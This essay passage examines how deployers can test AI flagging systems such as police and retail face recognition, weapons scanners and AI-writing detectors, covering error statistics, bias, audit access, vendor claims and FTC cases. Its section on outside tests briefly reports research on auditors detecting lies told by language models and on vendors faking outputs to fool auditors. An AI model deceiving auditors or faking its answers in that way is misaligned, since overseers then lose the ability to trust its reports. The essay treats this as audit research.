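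Wilding and Boffey reported that, at certain settings, the system produces false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. That matches the results at the 0.80 setting, where the rate for white women was 0.1 percent. But the test included only 82 white women, with about ten searches each, so 0.1 percent is roughly one false match. One more false match would have halved the ratio. The size of the gap is therefore very uncertain, but there is no real doubt that it exists.

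In these searches, a false match harms a stranger in the database rather than the person in the crime picture, and the two usually belong to the same group. When the laboratory searched equally often for each group at a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up a sixth of the database but 37 percent of the top-ranked false candidates. When it weighted the searches to match police arrests, which are mostly of men, Black women's share of the false candidates fell to 9 percent. The mix of people in the crime pictures can therefore have more effect on who is falsely matched than the software's own bias.

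According to Wilding and Boffey, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias, but the following month it gave in to lobbying from police forces and reversed the change. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 percent.

The police can't tell from that fall how many useful leads they lost. On the laboratory's clear photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 loses only about 7 percent of the correct matches. The much steeper fall in real searches could mean that most of the lost leads were wrong, or that poor crime pictures get low scores even when the match is right. The police could find out which by running pictures from solved cases at both thresholds.

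The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold police now use. However, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts the chance of finding the right person at the operational setting at over 99 percent, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower in the laboratory's results. At 0.80, nearly one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned someone else. The real database is more than 100 times the size of the test one, so false matches could be even more common.

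### How many trials a test needs

A shop that sees no false alerts in a test still needs to know how high the true rate could be. If the false positive rate is f, the chance of no false alert in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nf) when f is small. It falls to 5 percent when nf is about 3. So after n trials without a false alert, the shop can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

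The shop in the earlier example needs a false positive rate below 1 in 2,200 for correct alerts to outnumber false ones.

| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no false alert | Trials for six demographic groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 18,000 |
| 1 in 2,200 | 6,600 | 39,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 180,000 |

Each group needs its own trials because a good result for white men is no evidence of how well the system works for Black women. The six groups here are men and women of three ethnicities, as in the laboratory's tests. Adding age bands would multiply the number of trials again.

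Even 6,600 trials are barely enough for the shop, because a good system could fail by chance. A system that averages one false alert per 10,000 trials has only a 52 percent chance of completing 6,600 trials without one. If the shop allows one false alert, it needs about 10,400 trials for the same confidence, and the good system's chance of passing rises to 72 percent.

Mansfield needed fewer walks because he used a watchlist of 178,000 custody photographs, about 18 times as long as a typical police list of 10,000 images. At a threshold of 0.64, 4,000 walks produced no false alerts. By the rule of three, that puts an upper limit of about 1 in 1,300 on the false alert rate for the long list. Dividing by 17.8 gives a limit of about 1 in 24,000 for the typical list, which is close to Mansfield's own figure. A shop could use the same method, but it can't borrow custody photographs from the police.

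Measuring sensitivity takes far fewer trials. If 100 people on a test list each walk past once and the system spots 51, its true sensitivity is probably between 41 and 61 percent. That is precise enough to show that a system advertised at 89 percent is not working properly in that shop.

### Why ten walks by one person are not ten trials

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but a volunteer has the same face on every walk, so her tenth walk adds little to what the tester learned from the first.

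In the National Physical Laboratory's 2026 test of the Corsight software, which Essex Police use, three volunteers caused all seven false alerts at a threshold of 55. The averages for each group imply that one Black woman caused five of the seven, on half of her ten walks. A Black man and an Asian man caused one each. The margin of error was about twice what it would have been for independent walks, so the test's roughly 4,000 walks gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones.

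With the same degree of repetition, the example shop would need about 26,000 walks instead of 6,600, which means 2,600 volunteers walking past ten times each. Alternatively, it could ask 6,600 people to walk past once each. Repeat walks are still useful because they cover different angles and moments in the crowd, but recruiting more people improves the estimate much faster.

Some faces cause more false matches because the software represents them with numbers close to those for many other people's faces. This can affect a whole group if the software was trained on too few of its members' faces to learn to tell them apart.

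It is not always clear why a particular person scores high against other people. Mansfield could not find a specific reason why one of his volunteers scored above 0.6 against five different people in the database. High scores between identical twins are easier to explain. A pair in the same study scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, as high as two pictures of one person often do. A threshold high enough to separate the twins would also have rejected many correct matches.

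The laboratory's list contained equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women, so a shop with a less balanced list should expect a different mix of people to trigger its false alerts.

### When a test finds no difference between groups

A finding of "no statistically significant difference" can mean that a system treats groups equally, or that the test was too small to detect a difference. In the Corsight test, the National Physical Laboratory judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55, partly because the differences in false alerts were not significant. But false alerts affected only three people, which the laboratory itself says was too few to reveal a difference.

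The results at lower thresholds suggest that there is a racial difference in false alerts. At 45, 27 people triggered 48 false alerts, and the false positive rate was 3.5 percent for Black volunteers and 0.1 percent for white ones. At 50, the rates were 1.7 percent and zero. Mansfield found the same pattern in NEC's software. At 0.60 the differences were not significant, but at 0.56 Black people made up 22 of the 33 volunteers with a false alert. Raising the threshold made false alerts rare for everyone, but that doesn't show that the remaining ones are spread evenly.

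Treating an insignificant difference as a pass also gives deployers a reason to run small tests, because a test with fewer volunteers is less likely to find a significant difference. A better rule would set a maximum false positive rate and require enough evidence that each group's rate is below it. At a threshold of 55 with a list of 18,000 images, the estimated rate for Black women was about 1 in 1,200, just within the College of Policing's guideline of 1 in 1,000. But that estimate is based on five alerts, all for the same woman, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 400.

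### Two tests of one system in Essex

Essex Police got very different results from two outside tests of its Corsight software. University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past cameras on police vans in Chelmsford. At a threshold of 55, the system correctly identified 50.7 percent of people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The National Physical Laboratory measured 89 percent at the same threshold.

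Both figures could be right. The laboratory used its video from London and Cardiff, with watchlist pictures taken on the same day as the walks. Mansfield had warned that older pictures would probably give worse results. The Cambridge test used Essex's own equipment on a street in Essex. A poorer camera view could lower the scores of both correct and false matches, which would also help explain why the force had so few false alerts in live use. But nobody has established why the results differed. Essex's data ethics committee advised the force to bring the two research teams together to find out, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025).

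The tests also gave different results on bias. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the Cambridge researchers found the system significantly more likely to recognise Black people on the list than people from other groups. The laboratory found a similar pattern, but it was not significant. This difference disadvantages only people on the list, but it means that a wanted Black man is more likely to be caught than a wanted white man.

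False alerts were very rare in the Cambridge study, but four of the six people misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of the sample. If the software were equally likely to misidentify anyone, at least four of the six would be Black about 4 percent of the time. Six people are too few to measure the gap, but the laboratory also found a gap in this direction at low thresholds. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification, which is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge researchers' view that the result was "unlikely to be due to chance alone".

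The force had earlier made a more basic mistake when it said it would set its threshold at 0.6 or above to treat groups equally. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from Mansfield's test of NEC's software. Each algorithm has its own scoring scale, so a deployer cannot infer a safe threshold for one product from another's. After the two studies, the force took advice from the Police Chief Scientific Adviser and chose a threshold of 55, on the grounds that a higher one would cause it to miss too many offenders.

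Essex resumed live face recognition in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* cites a company announcement that the system scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. By the rule of three, that would put the false positive rate below about 1 in 118,000, if the scans were independent and officers discovered every mistake. The result is strong evidence that false alerts are rare, but it does not show whether the system misses half the people on the list.

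### Which deployers can afford to test

Almost any deployer can measure sensitivity, because 100 volunteers can walk past a camera in an afternoon. The test should be local, because in the Essex results the system recognised far fewer people in Chelmsford than would be expected from the national figure.

A single shop cannot measure the false positive rate before launch because it cannot recruit thousands of volunteers. A large chain could do so by asking 6,600 employees across its branches to walk once past the camera in their own shop. This would also test the software under hundreds of different lighting conditions. The chain would still struggle to get separate results for smaller ethnic groups, and it would need to make sure employees felt free to refuse.

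Where the law allows it, a shop could instead scan its customers against a dummy list of consenting people who are certain to be elsewhere, such as staff at a branch in another country. Every alert would be false, so staff would not need to approach anyone. At 10,000 visits a week, the shop would reach 30,000 trials in three weeks, although regular customers would count several times. The dummy list must match the real one in length, picture quality and mix of people. The main objection is that the shop would scan thousands of people's faces just to test a product, which the Rite Aid order would probably not allow.

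Universities can test AI-writing detectors much more easily, because they can use old essays instead of recruiting volunteers. If a detector flags none of 300 essays written before ChatGPT, each by a different student, its false positive rate on that kind of writing is probably below 1 percent.

For most police forces and small retailers, a pooled test is the only realistic way to measure rare false alerts and compare error rates between groups. It also lets them compare products. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the Idemia algorithm on the 2022 dataset used for Cognitec's, so police can compare the two on the same volunteers. But shops have no equivalent national programme, and NIST tests only the products that companies choose to submit.

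A deployer can use a pooled result in place of a local one if it has the same software version and settings, and if its cameras, pictures and watchlist are similar to those in the test. A simple formula can adjust the result for the length of the watchlist, but not for blur. An experiment with synthetic faces, *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), found that blur, low resolution and changes of pose increased errors, and increased them more for marginalised racial and gender groups. A system that passed a test on clear photographs could therefore be less accurate and less fair on CCTV frames.

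The age of the test also matters. Essex Police's equality assessment (2026) lists NIST and US Department of Homeland Security results from July 2022 that the supplier provided during procurement. The force began regular deployments in August 2024. Before relying on results that old, a force should ask the supplier to confirm in writing that they apply to the version it is buying.

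## What outside tests miss, and what the vendor must supply

An outside test can tell a deployer how often a system was wrong during the test. A sceptic can object that this does not justify accusing anyone next month, when the light, the crowd or the software may have changed. The dispute is about assurance, meaning evidence good enough to justify relying on a system for a stated use. The sceptic's argument runs as follows:

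1. A deployer may act on alerts only if it has good evidence that they are reliable in its own setting.
2. Such evidence requires knowledge of the model's inner workings or training.
3. Vendors withhold that knowledge.
4. So deployers cannot justify acting on alerts.

If the sceptic's argument were sound, it would rule out nearly every flagging system that a shop, school or police force can buy. Its main support comes from a paper by Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* is mostly about large general-purpose models, and it concludes only that auditors who can see more can scrutinise more, which is a much weaker claim than the sceptic's.

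### How good the evidence has to be

A deployer clearly needs some evidence before it accuses people. The amount, like the precision required, depends on how much harm a false alert does before staff check the facts. A fraud team that quietly rereads a benefit claim needs little evidence, while police officers who point guns at a pupil need a great deal. Most confrontations in shops also harm the customer before anyone has checked, so the sceptic's first premise applies to them.

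### Whether measuring errors requires an inside view

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that good evidence requires knowledge of the model's workings. mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a reply to Casper and colleagues by a professional auditor of algorithms, rejects this claim outright. The auditor argues that an audit should establish whether a system harms people, and that the engineers who fix it should find out why. The auditor also prefers records of how a system treated real people to invented test cases. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats the ability to query a system as the minimum for an informative audit, and adds that the results of querying it faithfully reflect how the system would behave in practice.

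In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, then trained other models as auditors to estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups. Some auditors saw only the classifier's yes-or-no answers, while others also saw its scores and intermediate calculations. Seeing the scores and calculations reduced the average error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03. Asking the classifier more questions, up to 100 for each estimate, reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller auditors.

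These classifiers were far simpler than face recognition software, and the auditors were estimating a gap in predictions, not an error rate. The result should still apply to error rates in face recognition, because both quantities are averages of a system's outputs.

Knowing how a vendor trained its model might not help much in judging the model's fairness. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers still have limited insight into how development choices affect fairness in use.

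### What an outside test leaves out

Casper and colleagues make a stronger case about conditions that nobody tested. A system can receive far more inputs than anyone can test, so the tester has to guess which ones matter.

Suppose the example shop's software wrongly flags 10 percent of innocent customers when low winter sun shines through the door behind them, which happens on 1 visit in 1,000. With 10,000 visits a week, the shop gets about one extra false alert each week. A test of 6,600 walks spread over the year would include about seven in that light, and there is a roughly even chance that none of those would produce a false alert. A test in June would include no walks in that light, however many volunteers took part. A vendor that knew its training pictures contained few backlit faces could have told the shop when to test.

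Inspecting a model's internal workings has a similar weakness. In another of their experiments, Goyal and colleagues trained auditors to detect lies told by language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, auditors with full access to the models' intermediate calculations averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on new kinds. Casper and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to analyse large models thoroughly. Inspecting a model's internal workings therefore may not show how it will behave in untested conditions.

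Outside tests are also poor at explaining errors. A deployer often needs a diagnosis to decide whether a result from one shop applies to the next, although, as mathbabe points out, it can switch off a bad system without one. If two of a chain's twenty branches get ten times as many false alerts as the rest, the cause could be their cameras or the faces of their customers. The chain can test the first explanation by swapping cameras between branches. It is much harder for the chain to find out why the model confuses certain faces, or whether the false alerts come from a filter that the vendor applies to the model's output.

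A dishonest vendor can also fake its answers. Goyal and colleagues simulated developers who secretly returned a classifier's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the yes-or-no answer did no better than guessing, however many questions they asked. Those who saw scores and intermediate calculations reached about 0.7 on average. Access to the model therefore matters much more for detecting faked answers than for measuring a gap between groups, although even full access left many fakes undetected.

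A deployer can make such cheating harder even if it cannot inspect the system. If volunteers walk past the shop's ordinary cameras on an unannounced day, the vendor cannot tell them from customers. The risk of cheating is greater when the deployer sends a labelled batch of test pictures to the vendor's own servers.

### Silent updates

Even an honest and thorough test covers only the version the deployer tested. Many vendors run the software on their own servers and can change it overnight. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change.

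Say the shop's system passes its test with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, which means one false alert a week and a precision of about 82 percent. The vendor then releases a version that gives slightly higher scores to everyone. The shop keeps the same threshold, so its false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000 and its test report is out of date. Staff now get ten false alerts a week, and precision falls to 31 percent.

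The shop can detect many such changes from outside by storing 1,000 pairs of photographs, running them through the software every week and comparing the scores. Face recognition software normally gives the same score to the same two pictures, so a different score is a sign that something has changed and that the shop should repeat its test. This works only if the product lets customers submit stored pictures, which is one reason to ask for that feature before buying.

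### When the system is a general-purpose language model

Updates are harder to spot when a deployer builds its flagging system on a general-purpose language model. For example, a welfare agency might instruct such a model to read claims and flag those that look fraudulent. The agency's tests then cover only that model and that wording of the instruction.

Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions shows why the wording matters. All eight set-ups used the same model, and their accuracy ranged only from 68.2 to 70.3 percent. Yet 24.3 percent of the questions got different labels from different set-ups, and for 17.9 percent the label was right under some set-ups and wrong under others. If the same happened with fraud flags, the agency could change its instruction, see the same accuracy and not notice that it was now flagging different people.

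Yorke also ran one set-up five times with identical settings, and 5.4 percent of the questions changed label at least once. The task was sorting questions into 21 topics, so the rate may be quite different for flagging fraudulent claims. But a claimant has good reason to object to a flag that depends on which run the agency happened to use.

A rule that sends uncertain cases to a person does not solve this. Yorke applied one such rule, based on a score taken from the model's output, to all eight set-ups. It would have sent a reviewer 0.9 percent of the answers under one set-up and 41 percent under another. An agency with 1,000 claims could truthfully say that people check the uncertain ones, whether they checked nine or 410.

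Yorke's study also ran into the update problem. The five repeat runs were done about five months after the main experiment and used a general model name, which may refer to different versions over time. Yorke therefore could not tell how much of the variation between set-ups came from their wording and how much from changes to the model. An agency can avoid this by requiring a dated version that the vendor promises not to alter.

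The organisation can also rerun stored test cases, allowing for random variation. Two runs with nothing changed between them disagreed on an average of 2.8 percent of labels, or about 28 in 1,000. If 50 or more of 1,000 answers changed from one week to the next, chance alone would be unlikely to explain it.

### What vendors could reveal without opening the model

Vendors withhold a lot, and some of their reasons are good. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders can use even ordinary queries to copy a model or extract its training data. Vendors also have an interest in limiting scrutiny. When Google lobbied the European Union over the AI Act in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

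A company can let auditors examine its model without losing control of it. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work in a secure room at the company, or run their analyses remotely without being able to copy the model. Financial auditors already see confidential records under similar restrictions. But these arrangements suit a national regulator or a specialist auditor better than a school, which has nobody qualified to do the audit.

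Most deployers would get more use from what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" information, such as documentation, descriptions of the training data and the vendor's own test results. A vendor can supply much of this without revealing its code or weights.

| What the deployer needs to know | What the vendor should supply | Can the deployer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which unusual conditions to test | Known failures and a description of the training data | Partly, by testing in those conditions |
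| Whether the advertised accuracy applies to its own use | The full test report, including failures, settings and picture quality | Yes for common errors, with difficulty for rare ones |
| Whether an old test result still holds | The version number and advance notice of updates | Usually, with stored test cases |
| Who made the underlying model | The developer's name and any limits it has set on use | Rarely |

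Deployers can measure a system's errors without access to the model's inner workings, and vendors can reveal most of what would make those measurements more useful. The sceptic's conclusion therefore does not follow for deployers in general. A narrower version of the argument applies when a vendor won't identify the version, give notice of changes or describe known failures. The deployer then has much weaker grounds for acting on alerts, because it can't tell how long its own test results will remain valid.

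### What a vendor's word is worth

Information from a vendor helps only if it is true. The FTC has brought cases against three vendors over claims about their products. All three cases ended in settlements, so no court tested the allegations.

| Vendor and product | What it claimed | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Evolv, weapons scanners | Detects all weapons and ignores harmless items | Missed weapons in schools and flagged laptops, binders and water bottles |
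| IntelliVision, face recognition | "Zero gender or racial bias", after training on millions of faces | Error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and training used about 100,000 people |
| Workado, AI-writing detector | 98.3 percent accuracy | At best 74.5 percent on non-academic text |

Evolv had scanners in more than 800 American schools. In October 2022, one of them reportedly failed to detect a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a pupil. According to the FTC, school officials responded by making the system more sensitive, which led to a 50 percent false alarm rate. This probably means that half of the people screened set off a false alarm, because if it meant that half of the alerts were false, the scanners would have been finding a real weapon for every false alarm.

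The settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting how well its scanners detect weapons, how often they give false alarms, or the results of any testing. Evolv disputed the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), the company stressed that the FTC had not challenged the technology's "fundamental effectiveness".

IntelliVision's customers could have checked its main claims for free. The company had submitted its software to NIST, whose website showed that the software's error rates differed between groups. *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, from the FTC, adds that the software was not among the 100 best products in December 2023 when ranked by how often it missed true matches. But no outside test would have revealed that the "millions of faces" the company claimed were altered copies of pictures of about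 100,000 people; finding that out took an investigator with the power to demand documents.

The case also clarified that the vendor bears the risk of a vague claim. "Zero bias" can mean several things, and a vendor might defend the claim by choosing the meaning that is easiest to satisfy. FTC commissioner Andrew Ferguson argued that a reasonable customer could take it to mean that the rates of false positives and misses are the same across groups, and that IntelliVision needed evidence for every reasonable reading.

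According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway built the model that Workado sold. They made it for an undergraduate thesis and published it online. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado sold it mainly for checking marketing copy and other everyday writing, and claimed that it also worked on text from other chatbots. The company took its 98.3 percent figure from the students' results on academic text. On other kinds of writing, the model caught only 53.2 percent of AI-generated text.

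The FTC's comparison to a coin toss makes the detector look worse than it was, because a coin toss would also flag half of the texts written by people. If the 74.5 and 53.2 percent come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the human ones. An accused student would want to know this false-alert rate, but Workado's headline claim did not include it. The company presented false alerts as a strength, saying its detector "will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic".

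Ordinary use, a public test and the original developers' results were enough to expose the exaggerated performance claims in these cases, without access to any model's code. Claims about where a model came from are harder for a buyer to check. Workado's customers could have found the students' results only if they had known whose model it was.

Legal action against a vendor makes its future claims somewhat more trustworthy. The IntelliVision order became final in January 2025 and lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. The order bars the company from claiming accuracy or lack of bias without competent and reliable testing. The Workado order, final since August 2025, goes further. The company must post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at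 Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025).

But enforcement is slow. IntelliVision advertised its software as free of bias for more than five years before the FTC acted. A rule against false claims also does not require a vendor to make any claims, so the FTC has no promise to test when a company disclaims all accuracy, as Rite Aid's first vendor did.

### How banks test models they cannot open

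Banks faced this problem long before shops did. In 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued SR 11-7, guidance on the risks of relying on models. They told banks to validate their own use of bought-in models, even if the vendor kept the code secret. Banks were to obtain the vendor's evidence of how it had developed and tested the model, along with the model's known limitations. Where a bank could not inspect the model, it was to rely more on testing how the output changed with the inputs, and on comparing the results with other models or data. It also needed a plan in case the vendor withdrew the product.

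The guidance allowed a bank to rely on a model without examining its inner workings, but the bank still had to check the model even if the vendor withheld information about it.

Software that detects money laundering is a hard test of this approach, because most of its alerts lead to nothing. Suppose a bank's system raises an alert at a score of 80 and produces 1,000 alerts a month, of which investigators find 50, or 5 percent, suspicious enough to report to the authorities. To check this threshold, the bank can investigate a random sample of 200 customers who scored between 70 and 80 as if they had triggered alerts. If ten deserve a report, the rate is the same as among the alerts, and the bank is missing cases. If none do, the rate among all customers in that band is probably below 1.5 percent, and lowering the threshold would mostly create extra work.

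A bank can use this method to measure some of the system's misses without access to the model, provided the vendor lets the bank see scores below the threshold. A shop could do the same with near-matches, but it would have to store more customers' faces.

Banking is only a partial precedent, however. A report to the authorities records an investigator's suspicion, and the bank may never learn whether there was a crime, so it is measuring how often the software agrees with its investigators. The low precision is also much harder to defend if the bank freezes accounts before anyone investigates them. Large banks also employ specialists to validate models and have supervisors who examine their work, but few shops or schools have either.

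### Writing the duties into a contract

A deployer can ask for most of what it needs before it signs. The contract can require the vendor to hand over full test reports, name the developer of any underlying model and give notice of updates. It can also let the deployer keep the old version until it has tested the new one, and cancel without penalty if error rates exceed an agreed limit. Yorke suggests that public bodies keep a short record of the version and set-up they tested, any cases they excluded and anything they left untested. A contract could require the vendor to supply its part of that record.

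The right to cancel matters because a buyer that discovers a fault may otherwise have to keep paying. Evolv generally tied schools to multi-year contracts. Its settlement with the FTC required it to offer cancellation only to schools that had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. One commissioner, Holyoak (2024), supported the case but opposed this part of the order. Schools that had negotiated their own right to cancel would not have needed the FTC's help.

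Contract terms work only if the buyer can tell when the vendor breaks them. For example, if a vendor promises to announce updates, a shop is more likely to notice an unannounced one by running its stored photographs through the system every week than by waiting for an email.

### Certificates and shared tests

An independent certificate could spare each buyer the cost of its own investigation. The privacy group EPIC pointed out that ordinary consumers can't test an AI company's claims, and urged the FTC to make Workado submit its claims to an independent auditor. The FTC's order requires evidence but does not require it to come from an outsider.

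A certificate can easily cover something other than how well a system does its job. New York's court system approves AI tools for its staff, but Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, explains that approval means a product is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any particular task. Williams finds that legal institutions often respond to missing evidence about error rates by requiring more procedure, such as training and checklists. A school could make the same mistake if it treated a vendor's security certificate as evidence that the gun detector works.

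Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that outside assessors examine both how an organisation built and runs a system and what results it produces. They tried their method on a document-tagging tool and a tool for allocating housing assistance, and got encouraging reactions from six experts. But they don't claim to have shown that a better process leads to better results. For flagging systems, evidence of a good process should supplement measured error rates and never replace them.

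Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits on four levels, based on how much the auditor sees and how far it must trust the company. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Their proposal concerns developers of the most advanced AI models, but buyers of flagging systems would also benefit if audits were labelled by level. A certificate should at least state the version and settings tested, what the auditor could not see and who paid for the audit. It should also come with the full report, because a vendor that shows buyers only a summary can leave out its worst results.

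When buyers share their testing, the vendor doesn't choose what to publish. Shared testing can also quickly catch updates the vendor didn't announce. If a shop normally gets one false alert a week and an update doubles the rate, two false alerts in a week will look like bad luck. A hundred such shops that pool their records would see the weekly total rise from about 100 to about 200, which is very unlikely to be chance. The shops would need to agree on what counts as a false alert, and each would still have to check its own cameras.

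### Buyers with no bargaining power

A deployer can always refuse to buy. A shop without the system may suffer more thefts and assaults, but a vendor that will not even say which version it is supplying gives the buyer a good reason to go elsewhere. If enough large customers refuse, the vendor may change its terms, which could also benefit smaller customers.

A corner shop cannot secure such a change alone. It has no lawyer to negotiate the contract and no staff to run tests, and the vendor loses little if they fail to reach a deal. Williams found the same problem in New York's legal system, where legal aid programmes are supposed to track their own error rates under existing guidance, although they are among the organisations least equipped to do so. If every deployer had the same testing duty, a supermarket chain could easily afford to meet it, but a corner shop would find it close to impossible.

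Putting the expensive parts of the duty on the vendor would make more sense, because it can spread the cost over all its customers. The vendor would pay for independent tests of rare errors and of differences between groups. A law could also make it open the software to testers, as Washington State does for the systems its public agencies use. The shop would keep the duties only it can carry out, such as choosing decent pictures, recording what happened after each alert and sending a few volunteers past its camera.

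Until a law or a trade association arranges this, a small shop can limit what it does with an alert. A guard could respond by watching the customer, or by offering help as with anyone else, and confront the person only after seeing them steal something. An innocent customer might never know about the mistake, although the shop would still have to justify scanning everyone who came in.
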